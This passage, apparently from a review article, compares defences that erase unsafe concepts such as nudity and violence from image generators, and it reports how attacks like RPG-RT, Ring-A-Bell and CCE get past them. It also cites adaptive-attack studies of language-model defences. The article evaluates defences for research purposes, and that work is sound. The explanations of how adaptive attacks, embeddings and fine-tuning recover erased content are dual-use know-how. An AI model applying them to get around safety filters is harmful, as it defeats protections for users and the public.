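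That result depends heavily on AdvUnlearn, and excluding this one defence can change which family comes first. Without it, the weight edits' average under Ring-A-Bell rises from 19.9% to 26.4%, which is worse than the filters' 21.3%. Under SneakyPrompt, their average rises to 14.2%, which puts steering (13.8%) narrowly ahead. The average for the whole removal group under Ring-A-Bell rises from 35.4% to 40.4%.

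Within the removal group, Ring-A-Bell's success rate ranges from 0.25% against AdvUnlearn to 72.46% against SLD's strong setting. With only eight systems and such a wide spread, the mean is a poor guide to how well the attack would work against another removal system. SLD also appears twice in the group, so it has a quarter of the weight in the mean.

Which defence is more robust can also depend on the variant of an attack. P4D-K succeeds against SafetyDPO 7.40% of the time and against SafeGen 24.74%, while P4D-N succeeds against SafetyDPO 40.70% of the time and against SafeGen 3.65%.

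Rates also don't carry over well from one paper to another. SAFREE's developers had measured 11.4% for their own method under Ring-A-Bell and 57.0% for SLD's max setting. Cao and colleagues found 64.42% for SAFREE and 44.88% for SLD, reversing the order. The papers used different prompts and may also have run the attack with different settings.

The team also tested four themes other than nudity on GuardT2I and SLD's strong setting, with 30 prompts each. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against SLD fell from 72% for nudity to 4% for violence. Against RPG-RT, GuardT2I did better than SLD on violence (47% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62%), but SLD did much better at keeping out two named politicians (11% compared with 41%). The results on "discrimination" are hard to use because the detector counted faces with darker skin as unsafe.

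### From under 2% to over 40%

RPG-RT succeeds against AdvUnlearn 40.35% of the time, though the defence appears robust to the six existing attacks, none of which succeeds more than 1.93% of the time. (The paper's text gives this maximum as 2.04%, but its table gives 1.93%.) With 30 tries per prompt, RPG-RT succeeds at least once on every prompt, while the existing attacks do so on 6% to 47% of prompts.

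The gap is easiest to interpret with a definition from Farashah and colleagues. They define concept risk relative to a distribution of inputs, roughly as the chance that a prompt from that distribution leads to a picture showing the concept. Each attack supplies its own distribution. If R(a) is the risk under attack a, a defender who fears a determined attacker wants to know

R* = max R(a), over every attack the attacker could run.

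A test covers only a few attacks, so the highest success rate among them is a lower bound on R*. Testing another attack can raise this bound but never lower it. For AdvUnlearn, the bound was only about 2% with the six existing attacks, and the seventh raised it to about 40%. Averaging over all seven attacks would give 6.6%, which is misleading because an attacker can use the most effective one.

The bound assumes that the detector is right, since false positives could push a measured rate above the true one. R* also describes what a determined attacker could achieve, so ordinary users may see the concept far less often.

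RPG-RT's own rates are lower bounds too. Against SLD's max setting, Ring-A-Bell, which does not adjust to the defence, succeeded more often (44.88%) than RPG-RT (41.15%). RPG-RT also has to keep its pictures similar to what the original prompt would have produced. Relaxing this requirement raised its success rate against the safety checker from 43% to 78%.

The difference could be due to adaptation, or RPG-RT could simply be a stronger attack. One experiment separates the two by training the attack on one system and running it on another. Against the safety checker, it succeeded 43% of the time after training on the checker itself, but only 4% after training on SLD and 6% after training on Stable Diffusion 2. Those last two rates are lower than those of most existing attacks. Training on SLD did carry over to Stable Diffusion 2, where the attack succeeded 77% of the time, so what it learns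 is partly specific to a kind of defence.

The number of queries and the computing time do not explain the difference either. FLIRT used 30,000 queries and 33 hours of computing, while RPG-RT used 9,000 queries and about 24 hours.

The pattern also appeared in DALL·E 3, a commercial service. On ten prompts, the three existing black-box attacks succeeded between 0% and 4.67% of the time, while RPG-RT succeeded 31.33% of the time. Ten prompts is a small sample, but tests using only the existing attacks would have made DALL·E 3 look very robust.

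### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design of the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply this assumption to defences for language models. They criticise the common habits of reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts and of running a generic attack algorithm with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. In their view, a convincing test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power.

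They then attacked twelve published defences in this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences that reword the model's instructions, ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who beat the defences in every scenario.

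By this standard, most of the six existing attacks in the image comparison fall in between. P4D, SneakyPrompt and FLIRT use feedback from the system they attack, so they do more than reuse old prompts. But Cao and colleagues ran them with standard settings, and none was designed specifically to attack AdvUnlearn.

Papers also use "adaptive" to mean different things. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows how the defence works, including its decision rules, but has no access to weights or gradients. RPG-RT starts with no knowledge of the defence and adapts by trial and error. An attacker who also knew how the defence works might do better.

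*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed prompt sets can overestimate the robustness of concept removal. In its system, STACE, language-model agents propose a test, run it, and use the result to design the next one. STACE found 4.3% more failures than the best of five other methods based on language models. This modest gain suggests that any automated search would provide much of the benefit. STACE counts a test as successful if even one of several pictures shows the concept, so its rates are closer to the 30-try figures than to the rates per picture.

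Adaptive tests make it harder to compare families of defences. Nasr and colleagues picked whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and they warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. A tailored attack can show that a defence fails, but a ten-point difference between two defences may only reflect how good an attack someone found for each. RPG-RT partly avoids this problem by applying one learning procedure to all nineteen systems, though that procedure may suit some defences better than others.

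An attacker needs to train the attack only once. Cao and colleagues tried the trained attack on 94 new prompts without further training, and it still succeeded 97% of the time against Stable Diffusion 3, 70% against SLD and 38% against the safety checker. Real attackers may not go to the trouble of training it, which takes thousands of unsafe requests. A company that hosts a model could also sensibly block any account it notices sending that many.

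### Designers who attack their own defences

Developers of a defence can answer this criticism by running adaptive attacks themselves. Jing and colleagues did so for PromptSafe, attacking both its learned vector and the gate that sets the vector's strength. Before the attacks, 6.25% of pictures from the version they used were unsafe. Interfering with the vector's training raised this to 9.13%, and disturbing the text embedding to mislead the gate raised it to 11.00%.

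The second attack cut the gate's accuracy on malicious prompts from 99% to 70%. But the average toxicity score for those prompts fell only from 0.99 to 0.59, so PromptSafe still applied more than half of its correction. Both attacks kept their disturbances within fixed limits, and neither searched for a prompt that would defeat the whole system. A user of a finished service could not carry out the first attack at all. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence about resistance to a determined attacker.

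*DSS* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went considerably further. Its defence, also called DSS, is a steering method with two parts. A gate scores the U-Net's internal features for signs of the unwanted concept. If the score passes a threshold, the second part moves the features and the text embedding towards those of similar harmless captions. The team assumed an attacker who knows the method and its threshold and can optimise prompts or embeddings, but can't alter the system.

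They tested DSS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with increasingly specific attacks. These are the rates for sexual content or nudity:

| Kind of test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% |
| Ready-made attack prompts (Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion) | 2.5%, 3.5% |
| Existing attacks run against DSS (P4D, SneakyPrompt, UnlearnDiffAtk) | 13.0%, 17.5%, 19.5% |
| New attacks on the gate, on the correction, and on both | 17.5%, 25.5%, 23.0% |

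The rate rises at each stage, so DSS would have looked several times safer in a paper that stopped after the second row. The prompts from the new attacks succeeded at least 93.5% of the time on the undefended model, so DSS still blocked most of them. It did worse on weapons, where the attack on the correction succeeded 43.5% of the time.

Tailoring an existing attack also changed the ranking of other defences in the same tests. On 200 unmodified risky prompts, SafeGuider, which detects unsafe prompts and redirects them, let through 3.5%, and MACE, which edits the model's weights, let through 6.3%. When SneakyPrompt searched for new wordings against each defence separately, the rates rose to 36.3% for SafeGuider and 19.8% for MACE. The rate for SLD rose from 15.0% to 69.0%.

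The new attacks on DSS were probably not the strongest possible. The attack on both parts should be able to do at least as well as the attack on the correction alone, yet it did slightly worse on sexual content. Gong, Zhou and colleagues gave all three attacks the same budget, and the attack on both parts apparently used it less efficiently because it pursued two goals at once. They leave stronger attackers and coordinated multi-stage attacks to future work.

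Their tests still help identify which part of the defence matters. The team replaced the harmless captions that DSS selects for each concept with one generic safe reference and repeated the attack on the correction. The attack's success rate for sexual content rose from 25.5% to 84.0%, while the gate missed the same 2% of cases in both versions.

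## Thirteen methods on ordinary and attack prompts

The nineteen-system comparison mostly concerns attacks on one theme, nudity. Chen and colleagues covered more themes but used only one attack, Ring-A-Bell. They tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror, first with ordinary unsafe prompts and then with the attack. Steering performs much better than fine-tuning in their overall results, but its lead depends on the theme, the strength setting and which methods are averaged.

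### Methods, prompts and detector

Four of the thirteen entries are steering defences, classed as post-hoc in the benchmark: the negative prompt and the medium, strong and max settings of SLD. The other nine count as fine-tuning, including ESD-u, ESD-x, UCE and AdvUnlearn. AC trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a harmless replacement. SalUn retrains the weights that respond most to unsafe pictures. MACE uses masks to locate the unsafe content in its training pictures and suppresses it there. SPM and SelfD add small trained parts to the U-Net, so they are arguably closer to SafePatch than to ESD.

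The ordinary prompts come from four sets: I2P, 500 sentences from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from the image-sharing site Lexica, and 30 prompts that insert unsafe phrases into a fixed template. Each model generates 8,015 pictures from them. Offensive wording was again a poor predictor of unsafe pictures. All the 4chan sentences score as highly toxic, yet only 23% of the original model's pictures for them were unsafe, compared with 76% for the milder template prompts.

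The detector is the visual question-answering model that missed few horror pictures in the team's check against human labels. It is given a picture and asked whether the picture shows a theme's keywords, and the picture counts as unsafe if the probability of "yes" exceeds 50%. The detector is somewhat strict, as its published scores imply that about a quarter of the pictures it flagged as horror were not labelled as horror by people. The defences use the same keywords to specify what to remove, which favours a defence that defines the theme as the detector does.

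The benchmark reports the erasure proportion, which is the relative drop in unsafe pictures, so a defence can keep the same score under attack while producing more unsafe pictures. Suppose the original model produces 400 unsafe pictures out of 1,000 and the defended model produces 100. The erasure proportion is (400 − 100) / 400 = 75%, and 10% of the defended model's pictures are unsafe. If attack prompts raise the two counts to 900 and 225, the erasure proportion is still 75%, but 22.5% of the defended model's pictures are unsafe, more than twice as many as before.

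### Averages for the two families

These are the mean erasure proportions, calculated from the published results for each method:

| | Steering (4) | Fine-tuning (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, all themes | 75.5% | 33.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell, all themes | 59.0% | 39.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 73.1% | 42.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell, horror | 56.2% | 29.6% |

Steering leads in every row except nudity, the theme that most papers test.

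The first two rows of the table are not comparable, so they don't show that fine-tuned models do better under attack than on ordinary prompts, even though the scores look that way. For the ordinary prompts, each method had to remove all three themes at once, using 14 keywords, whereas for Ring-A-Bell the team made a separate version for each theme. This makes a large difference for some methods. ESD-u removed only 5% of unsafe pictures when it had to cover all three themes, but 69% of nudity when that was its only target.

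An earlier version of the benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, allows a fairer comparison, because it reports both tests for the same single-theme models. The averages for the same thirteen methods are:

| | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, steering | 83.8% | 38.6% |
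| Nudity, fine-tuning | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| Violence, steering | 93.9% | 73.1% |
| Violence, fine-tuning | 56.3% | 42.9% |

For nudity, the attack reduced the effect of steering methods by more than half and that of fine-tuning methods by less than a third. For violence, it reduced the effect of both by a little under a quarter.

### One setting moves SLD from 32% to 96%

Results vary widely within each family of methods. Under Ring-A-Bell, the overall erasure proportion ranges from 32% to 96% for steering and from 6% to 94% for fine-tuning, while the family averages are only 19 points apart.

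Nearly all the spread in the steering family comes from one method, SLD, which removed 32% of unsafe pictures at its medium setting, 74% at strong and 96% at max. On nudity alone, the range was 3% to 94%. Steering would have averaged 33%, below fine-tuning, in a benchmark that included only the negative prompt and SLD's medium setting, and 85% in one that included only SLD's strong and max settings.

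The fine-tuning average is also sensitive to which methods it includes. It rises from 39.8% to 48.8% without SPM and SelfD, which scored 6% and 11%.

### The advice against steering

Chen and colleagues advise against post-hoc methods where security matters and recommend fine-tuning against attacks instead. Their attack results alone do not support avoiding post-hoc methods. SLD's max setting, which is post-hoc, scored highest under Ring-A-Bell at 96%, just ahead of AdvUnlearn at 94%.

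The reason for the advice is that anyone who has the weights and code can leave steering out. Ring-A-Bell does not test this, because it changes only the prompt and leaves every defence switched on. That reason is decisive for downloadable models, but for a hosted service the benchmark gives no reason to prefer AdvUnlearn to a strong setting of SLD. AdvUnlearn also took ten hours to train on one graphics card, while SLD needs no training.

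One attack is weak evidence for either method, and this one may overstate AdvUnlearn's robustness. Ring-A-Bell looks for prompts whose CLIP embedding is close to the unwanted concept, but AdvUnlearn retrains the CLIP text encoder, so prompts that carry an unsafe meaning in the original encoder may mean something else in the retrained one. This would help explain why AdvUnlearn removed more nudity under attack (92%) than on ordinary prompts (73%). The earlier version of the benchmark suggests another explanation, that AdvUnlearn overfitted to attack prompts during training.

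### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark covers 33 concepts, including celebrities, painters' styles, cartoon characters and three kinds of unsafe content: nudity, violence and disturbing scenes. Many I2P prompts lead to harmless pictures, so they had a language model write about 10,000 new prompts per concept. With these, the original model produced unsafe content 65% of the time, compared with 34% for I2P. They used Q16 to detect unsafe content.

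Under Ring-A-Bell, the share of unsafe pictures, averaged over five runs, was 0.801 for the original model. SLD, a steering defence, and ESD, a weight edit, did almost equally well, reducing the share to 0.496 and 0.479 respectively. UCE, another weight edit, offered hardly any protection, with a share of 0.776.

Five methods appear in both benchmarks. Converting the shares to erasure proportions gives this comparison for unsafe content as a whole:

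| | Ordinary, Chen and colleagues | Ordinary, Moon and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, Chen and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium | 58% | 47% | 32% | 38% |
| ESD-u | 5% | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| UCE | 26% | 7% | 46% | 3% |
| AC | 29% | 32% | 22% | 32% |
| MACE | 34% | 47% | 85% | 55% |

The results for SLD and AC are fairly close. Under attack, UCE comes second of the five in one benchmark and last in the other.

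Moon and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 57.7% of the time against SLD, 57.3% against the original model and 25.7% against ESD. The attack may have run without SLD's guidance, because its success rates against SLD and the original model were also nearly the same for celebrities, styles and characters. For celebrities it succeeded 58.7% of the time against SLD, although SLD had cut their appearance under ordinary prompts from 63% to 1%. SLD's apparent lack of protection therefore needs checking before anyone counts it against steering.

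### Nudity favours ESD, violence favours SLD

The two benchmarks show the same pattern, and a third supports it. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) kept only prompts that made the original model produce unsafe pictures in at least four of five tries. It divided these prompts into nudity and "harm", which includes violence, suicide and hate. The table gives erasure proportions for ESD and SLD in all three benchmarks. The first two rows come from Ring-A-Bell prompts.

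| | Nudity, ESD | Nudity, SLD | Violence or harm, ESD | Violence or harm, SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SLD medium) | 44% | 3% | 15% | 52% |
| Moon and colleagues (SLD medium) | 65% | 56% | 30% | 38% |
| Ren and colleagues | 85% | 49% | 34% | 59% |

ESD does better on nudity and SLD does better on violence in every row, though the size of the gap varies widely. A likely reason is that nudity has a fairly definite appearance, which fine-tuning can target with a few words. Ren and colleagues argue that prompts for broad concepts are too diverse for a limited list of words to cover. This problem should be worse for violence and hate than for nudity. Steering also depends on a list of words, but it compares the unsafe prediction with each picture as it forms, which may help when a prompt does not name the harm.

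### Keyword lists, settings and detectors

The keyword list probably explains most of the disagreement about UCE. The earlier version of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues tried two lists, its own and the 20 terms that SLD's developers chose. These were the erasure proportions for unsafe content overall:

| | Own list | SLD's 20 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 66% | 42% |
| SLD, medium | 53% | 34% |
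| SLD, max | 90% | 63% |
| UCE | 30% | −4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 57% |

With the 20 terms, UCE produced slightly more unsafe pictures than the original model. Moon and colleagues also gave UCE a ready-made list, apparently the same one, and they too found a small increase on I2P, from 33.9% to 35.6%. The two benchmarks therefore seem to give similar results for UCE when the list is the same.

SLD's max setting removed 94% of nudity here, but Ring-A-Bell succeeded against it 45% of the time in the nineteen-system comparison. A narrower keyword list may also explain this difference. Chen and colleagues gave SLD four keywords here, all about nudity, and Xiang and colleagues found that SLD works much better when its safety text names only the category at issue.

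The ranking of the families can reverse when there are more concepts to remove. Ren and colleagues removed copyrighted characters from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With one character to remove, the detector found it in 8% of SLD's pictures and about 1% of UCE's. With 100 characters, the figures were 75% for SLD and still about 1% for UCE. SLD has to fit all the names into one text, and the text encoder accepts only a limited number of words, whereas UCE gives each name its own term in an equation.

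Training settings matter for ESD. With all the themes combined, it removed 5% of unsafe pictures in Chen and colleagues' benchmark and 47% in Moon and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues attribute their low figure to settings that need adjusting for each concept. Moon and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, whereas its developers used 1,000.

The detectors also measure different things. Q16 detects inappropriate content in general, so a menacing picture can count as a failure to remove nudity even when the nudity is gone. The question-answering model checks for one theme at a time, but it tends to mistake poorly drawn faces for disturbing content. A defence that spoils faces can therefore appear to create horror, which may partly explain why MACE had an erasure proportion of −25% for horror on the 4chan prompts.

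Shared software can remove some of these differences. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a common pipeline for twelve methods, with nine measures and three attacks, and records the full settings of each run on a public leaderboard. Its default settings come from common practice or from each method's original paper. The methods are then tested with the same prompts and detectors, but users must still choose SLD's strength and the words to remove, and those choices changed the scores above by 30 points or more.

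### The cost in picture quality

Strong protection usually made ordinary pictures worse. The table covers versions that remove only nudity, so that the quality scores and erasure proportions describe the same models. The FID and CLIP scores are based on 10,000 everyday captions.

| | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium | 65% | 3% | 20.0 | 25.9 |
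| SLD, max | 97% | 94% | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| ESD-u | 69% | 44% | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| UCE | 66% | 49% | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 73% | 92% | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| MACE | 64% | 92% | 21.2 | 23.9 |

Three methods removed more than 90% of nudity under attack, but they made the generator worse in other respects. SLD's max setting has the worst FID in the table, and AdvUnlearn and MACE follow prompts least well. Judged on ordinary prompts alone, SLD's medium setting, UCE and MACE would look almost equally good.

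Removing all three themes at once harmed picture quality much more. MACE's FID rose to 51.2 and its CLIP score fell to 16.4, which suggests that its pictures often had little to do with the prompt. SLD's max setting had an FID of 33.4 and a CLIP score of 23.8. UCE's FID was 33.7 with the benchmark's own keywords and 18.5 with SLD's 20 terms. UCE kept its picture quality with the 20 terms because the edit changed very little, so it also did little to remove the unsafe content.

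A defence against nudity can also remove harmless body parts such as feet and bellies, and how much this affects its score depends on the formula. Suppose a detector finds 50 intimate and 50 other body parts before the defence, and 1 and 4 after it. The earlier version of the benchmark measures the fall in the intimate share of detected parts, from 50% to 20%, which gives 30 points. The later version subtracts the percentage of other parts removed from the percentage of intimate parts removed, 98% − 92%, which gives 6. A method that removes nearly everything can do well on the first measure but not on the second. SLD's max setting came first under the earlier formula, with 19 points, but scored only 4 under the later one, where the medium setting came first with 12.

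Moon and colleagues measured damage to related concepts by prompting each model with the 100 dictionary words whose CLIP embeddings were closest to the removed concept. The original model's images depicted the prompted word 61% of the time. When used to remove unsafe content, SLD reduced this to 54% and ESD to 12%, although the two methods had resisted Ring-A-Bell almost equally well. When the prompt asked for a baby, SLD produced one in all ten images and ESD in none.

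## Removal trained against attacks

AdvUnlearn is one of a group of weight edits whose training includes simulated attacks. Researchers developed these defences after tests in 2023 brought back concepts that earlier edits were supposed to have removed. In the thirteen-method benchmark, AdvUnlearn ranked near the top under Ring-A-Bell.

### Erased concepts that came back

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined seven removal methods, all that the team knew to have been published for Stable Diffusion by 19 September 2023. The team's white-box attack, usually called CCE, learns a new word embedding that makes the erased model draw the concept, without changing the model's weights. The attack recreated concepts that the methods had supposedly erased. The team concluded that the methods were probably filtering inputs, so the models no longer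 responded to certain words but could still draw what those words described.

Two other attacks from the same year, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, could bring back erased concepts with ordinary text alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk brought back nudity on 73% of test prompts, churches on 60% and Van Gogh's style on 36% after ESD had erased them. After UCE, it brought back Van Gogh's style on 96%. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* traces such failures to the network's hidden states, which existing edits deactivate and attacks can reactivate.

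### AdvUnlearn: a simulated attacker in the training loop

One response is to attack the model while editing it. RECE does this with a formula, handling one embedding per round. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which uses fine-tuning instead. AdvUnlearn borrows adversarial training from image recognition, where developers train a classifier on pictures altered to fool it.

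AdvUnlearn's objective has two levels. The outer level is the defender's, and adjusts the weights θ:

minimise L_ESD(θ, c*)

The inner level is the attacker's, and chooses c*, the altered prompt that works best against the current weights:

c* = the prompt c′ close to c that minimises ‖ε_θ(z_t, c′) − ε_frozen(z_t, c)‖²

Here c is the concept's own prompt and ε_frozen is the original model's noise estimate. The inner error is small when the edited model responds to c′ as the original model responded to c. L_ESD is ESD's training loss, applied to c* instead of to the concept's name. Training alternates between the two levels for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the simulated attacker takes 30 steps against the current model, and the defender then takes one step, treating the resulting c* as another name for the concept.

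Zhang and colleagues first added the simulated attacker to ordinary ESD, which edits the U-Net. Resistance improved, but harmless pictures got much worse. They then added a term that penalises changes on prompts the model should still follow:

γ · average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, c̃) − ε_frozen(z_t, c̃)‖²

The prompts c̃ come from a list of 243 simple descriptions of everyday objects, from which a language model had removed anything related to the concept. The table shows what each choice did to nudity removal:

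| Training | Part edited | UnlearnDiffAtk success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with simulated attacks | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| The same, with the penalty | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn, final version | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

In the U-Net, the penalty restored most of the lost picture quality but removed most of the added resistance to attack. Moving the edit to the text encoder reduced this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also chose the encoder because it has fewer parameters than the U-Net, so training converges faster, and because other generators can reuse it.

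The last two rows show that plain ESD, applied to the encoder without simulated attacks, resisted UnlearnDiffAtk better than AdvUnlearn did, though it ruined the pictures. Some of AdvUnlearn's resistance therefore probably comes from editing the encoder rather than from training against simulated attacks.

How much of the encoder needs retraining depends on the concept. For objects and styles, retraining only the first layer gave satisfactory results. For nudity, retraining more layers kept increasing resistance to attacks, which suggests that nudity is harder to remove.

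The final version still reduces image quality somewhat. For nudity, the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290, so pictures matched their prompts less well. The drop was smaller for Van Gogh's style (to 0.308) and for churches (to 0.305), where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 2% and 6% of the time. When Farashah and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to remove one celebrity, a face detector found a face in only 71% of the pictures that would otherwise have shown that person, so part of the apparent success came from pictures with no face.

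Training is also slow, at 79 seconds a round on one graphics card, or about 22 hours for all 1,000 rounds. Cutting the simulated attack to a single step reduced each round to 12 seconds but raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 21% to 29%.

### STEREO and Receler

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) argues that repeated rounds of attack and repair overburden a single model, because each round adds another prompt to defend against while the model must still draw everything else well. It also argues that such training misses "blind spots" in the embedding space because the simulated attacks do not search widely enough.

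STEREO therefore uses the rounds only to find weaknesses. Its first stage erases the concept, learns an embedding that brings it back, erases again with that embedding included, and repeats. The resulting model is robust but badly degraded, so STEREO discards it and keeps the embeddings. The second stage edits the original model once, steering it away from all of these embeddings and towards harmless "anchor" concepts that help preserve ordinary pictures.

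The list has to come from a search. When Srivatsan and colleagues tried erasing "church" along with its synonyms, CCE still brought churches back.

*Receler* (2023) introduced an earlier method that leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged and trains small added parts called erasers. Training alternates between erasing the concept and learning prompts that recover it. In one of the paper's examples, the erased model replaces two white puppies with two people in furry white clothes, so the picture still makes sense. As with SafePatch, removing the added parts restores the original generator.

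### Attacks that the training did not include

A defence trained against attacks should do well on the attacks it trained with. The harder test is an attack of another kind. Zhang and colleagues supplied one themselves by running CCE against AdvUnlearn:

| Concept removed | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21% | 39% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
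| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

UnlearnDiffAtk has to find real tokens, whereas CCE can use an embedding that corresponds to no word. AdvUnlearn's simulated attacker also works with embeddings, but it has to stay close to the concept's prompt and is limited to 30 steps. CCE searches more freely and learns from pictures of the concept.

*VisualErase* tests several edits against CCE and against five attacks that search for text: PEZ (a general method for finding prompts), MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The text column gives the highest success rate among the five.

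| | Van Gogh, text | Van Gogh, CCE | Nudity, text | Nudity, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 60% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 20.0% | 46.5% |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 4.9% | 21.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 0.7% | 49.3% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

On Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn is far more robust than ESD against text attacks but far less robust against CCE. Training against attacks changed which attack works best, and testing with text attacks alone would not have shown this. The CCE results for nudity need more caution, because the attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time on the undefended model, which can certainly draw nudity. The embeddings probably suited some of the models better than others.

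STEREO does well in every column, but its first stage learns embeddings by textual inversion, the technique behind CCE, so CCE is close to what it trained on. Its low scores show that thorough training against one kind of attack can work, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds. Probes that use no text still recover the erased concepts from STEREO.

Text prompts alone can also defeat a defence that looks safe in these tables. RPG-RT, an attack that adapts its prompts by trial and error, succeeded 40.35% of the time against AdvUnlearn. How well the training protects a model therefore depends on how the attacker searches as well as on the kind of input used.

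A method can get a low score without training against attacks. SalUn, a weight edit with no simulated attacker, scored 0% for nudity under CCE and all five text attacks in the *VisualErase* comparison. But its FID was 31.1, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.7 for STEREO, so the edit had also damaged much else in the model.

### Embeddings and pictures as inputs

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) systematically tested whether resistance to text prompts carries over to other inputs, such as learned embeddings and starting latents. They point out that people already use learned embeddings to personalise a generator, and starting latents computed from a photograph to edit that photograph.

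The team used ESD, UCE and Receler to remove ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then generated pictures from 150 ordinary prompts per category and used an object detector to measure the share in which the removed object appeared. In the white-box tests, the attacker computes the embedding or latent with the erased model itself. In the black-box tests, the attacker has only a standard copy of Stable Diffusion, so they compute the embedding or latent with that copy and transfer it to the erased model.

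| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting latent with empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting latent with empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

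Receler's training clearly helped against more than text attacks. Embeddings learned on another copy of Stable Diffusion worked no better against Receler than ordinary prompts. Embeddings learned on the erased model itself worked much better, though still not as well as they did against ESD and UCE. Receler's advantage largely disappeared against attacks that used starting latents.

Receler's average stayed steady under Ring-A-Bell, but the rates for single categories changed greatly. The rate rose from 51% to 79% for automobiles and fell to zero for cats, deer and horses. With white-box embeddings, it rose from 2% to 92% for dogs but only from 3% to 18% for birds, so a developer who removed a single concept could not rely on the average.

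The results for starting latents are harder to interpret than the rest because each latent is made from a picture of the object, by running the denoising steps backwards. Running the steps forwards again roughly reverses this, so a latent made from a picture of an airplane produces a similar picture. The empty prompt makes this easier because it leaves only the unprompted prediction, which is least affected by edits tied to particular words.

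The results for UCE fit this explanation well. Latents from the original model worked as well against it (95.2%) as latents from the erased model (94.9%), presumably because its prediction without a prompt had hardly changed. When the prompt named the removed object, the black-box rate fell to 34.7%, because the edit then had a word to act on.

A model never trained on airplanes might also return an airplane in this test, because the latent already contains much of the picture. The rates above 90% are therefore weak evidence that the erased models retain the concepts. They still matter for photo editing, where a service may want to keep a concept out of the result even when a user supplies a picture of it.

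The team's own remedy, an add-on called IRECE, supports the same conclusion. It finds the part of the latent where the object is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. In the white-box test with the empty prompt, this reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. IRECE changes no weights, so replacing part of the input was enough to remove much of the effect.

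### Training the model again

None of these tests change the erased model's weights, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further, either to recover the concept or for some harmless purpose. A model that resists prompts may still regain the concept through this training, because the edit's objective covers only the model's behaviour at the end of the edit.

Weng and colleagues cite George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a few samples can revive erased concepts. Farashah and colleagues exclude such relearning attacks from their tests and call resistance to them an important direction for future work.

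Training on harmless concepts could have a similar effect, as the earlier two-number example for UCE illustrates. Erasing the forbidden word (1, 0) changed the matrix from (1, 1) to about (0.09, 1), which also lowered the output for a harmless concept, (0.8, 0.6), from 1.4 to 0.67. Suppose a user then trains the model on the harmless concept alone until that concept's output is 1.4 again. Each training step moves the matrix in the direction (0.8, 0.6), so it ends at about (0.67, 1.44). This raises the forbidden word's output from 0.09 to 0.67, although no training example contained the word.

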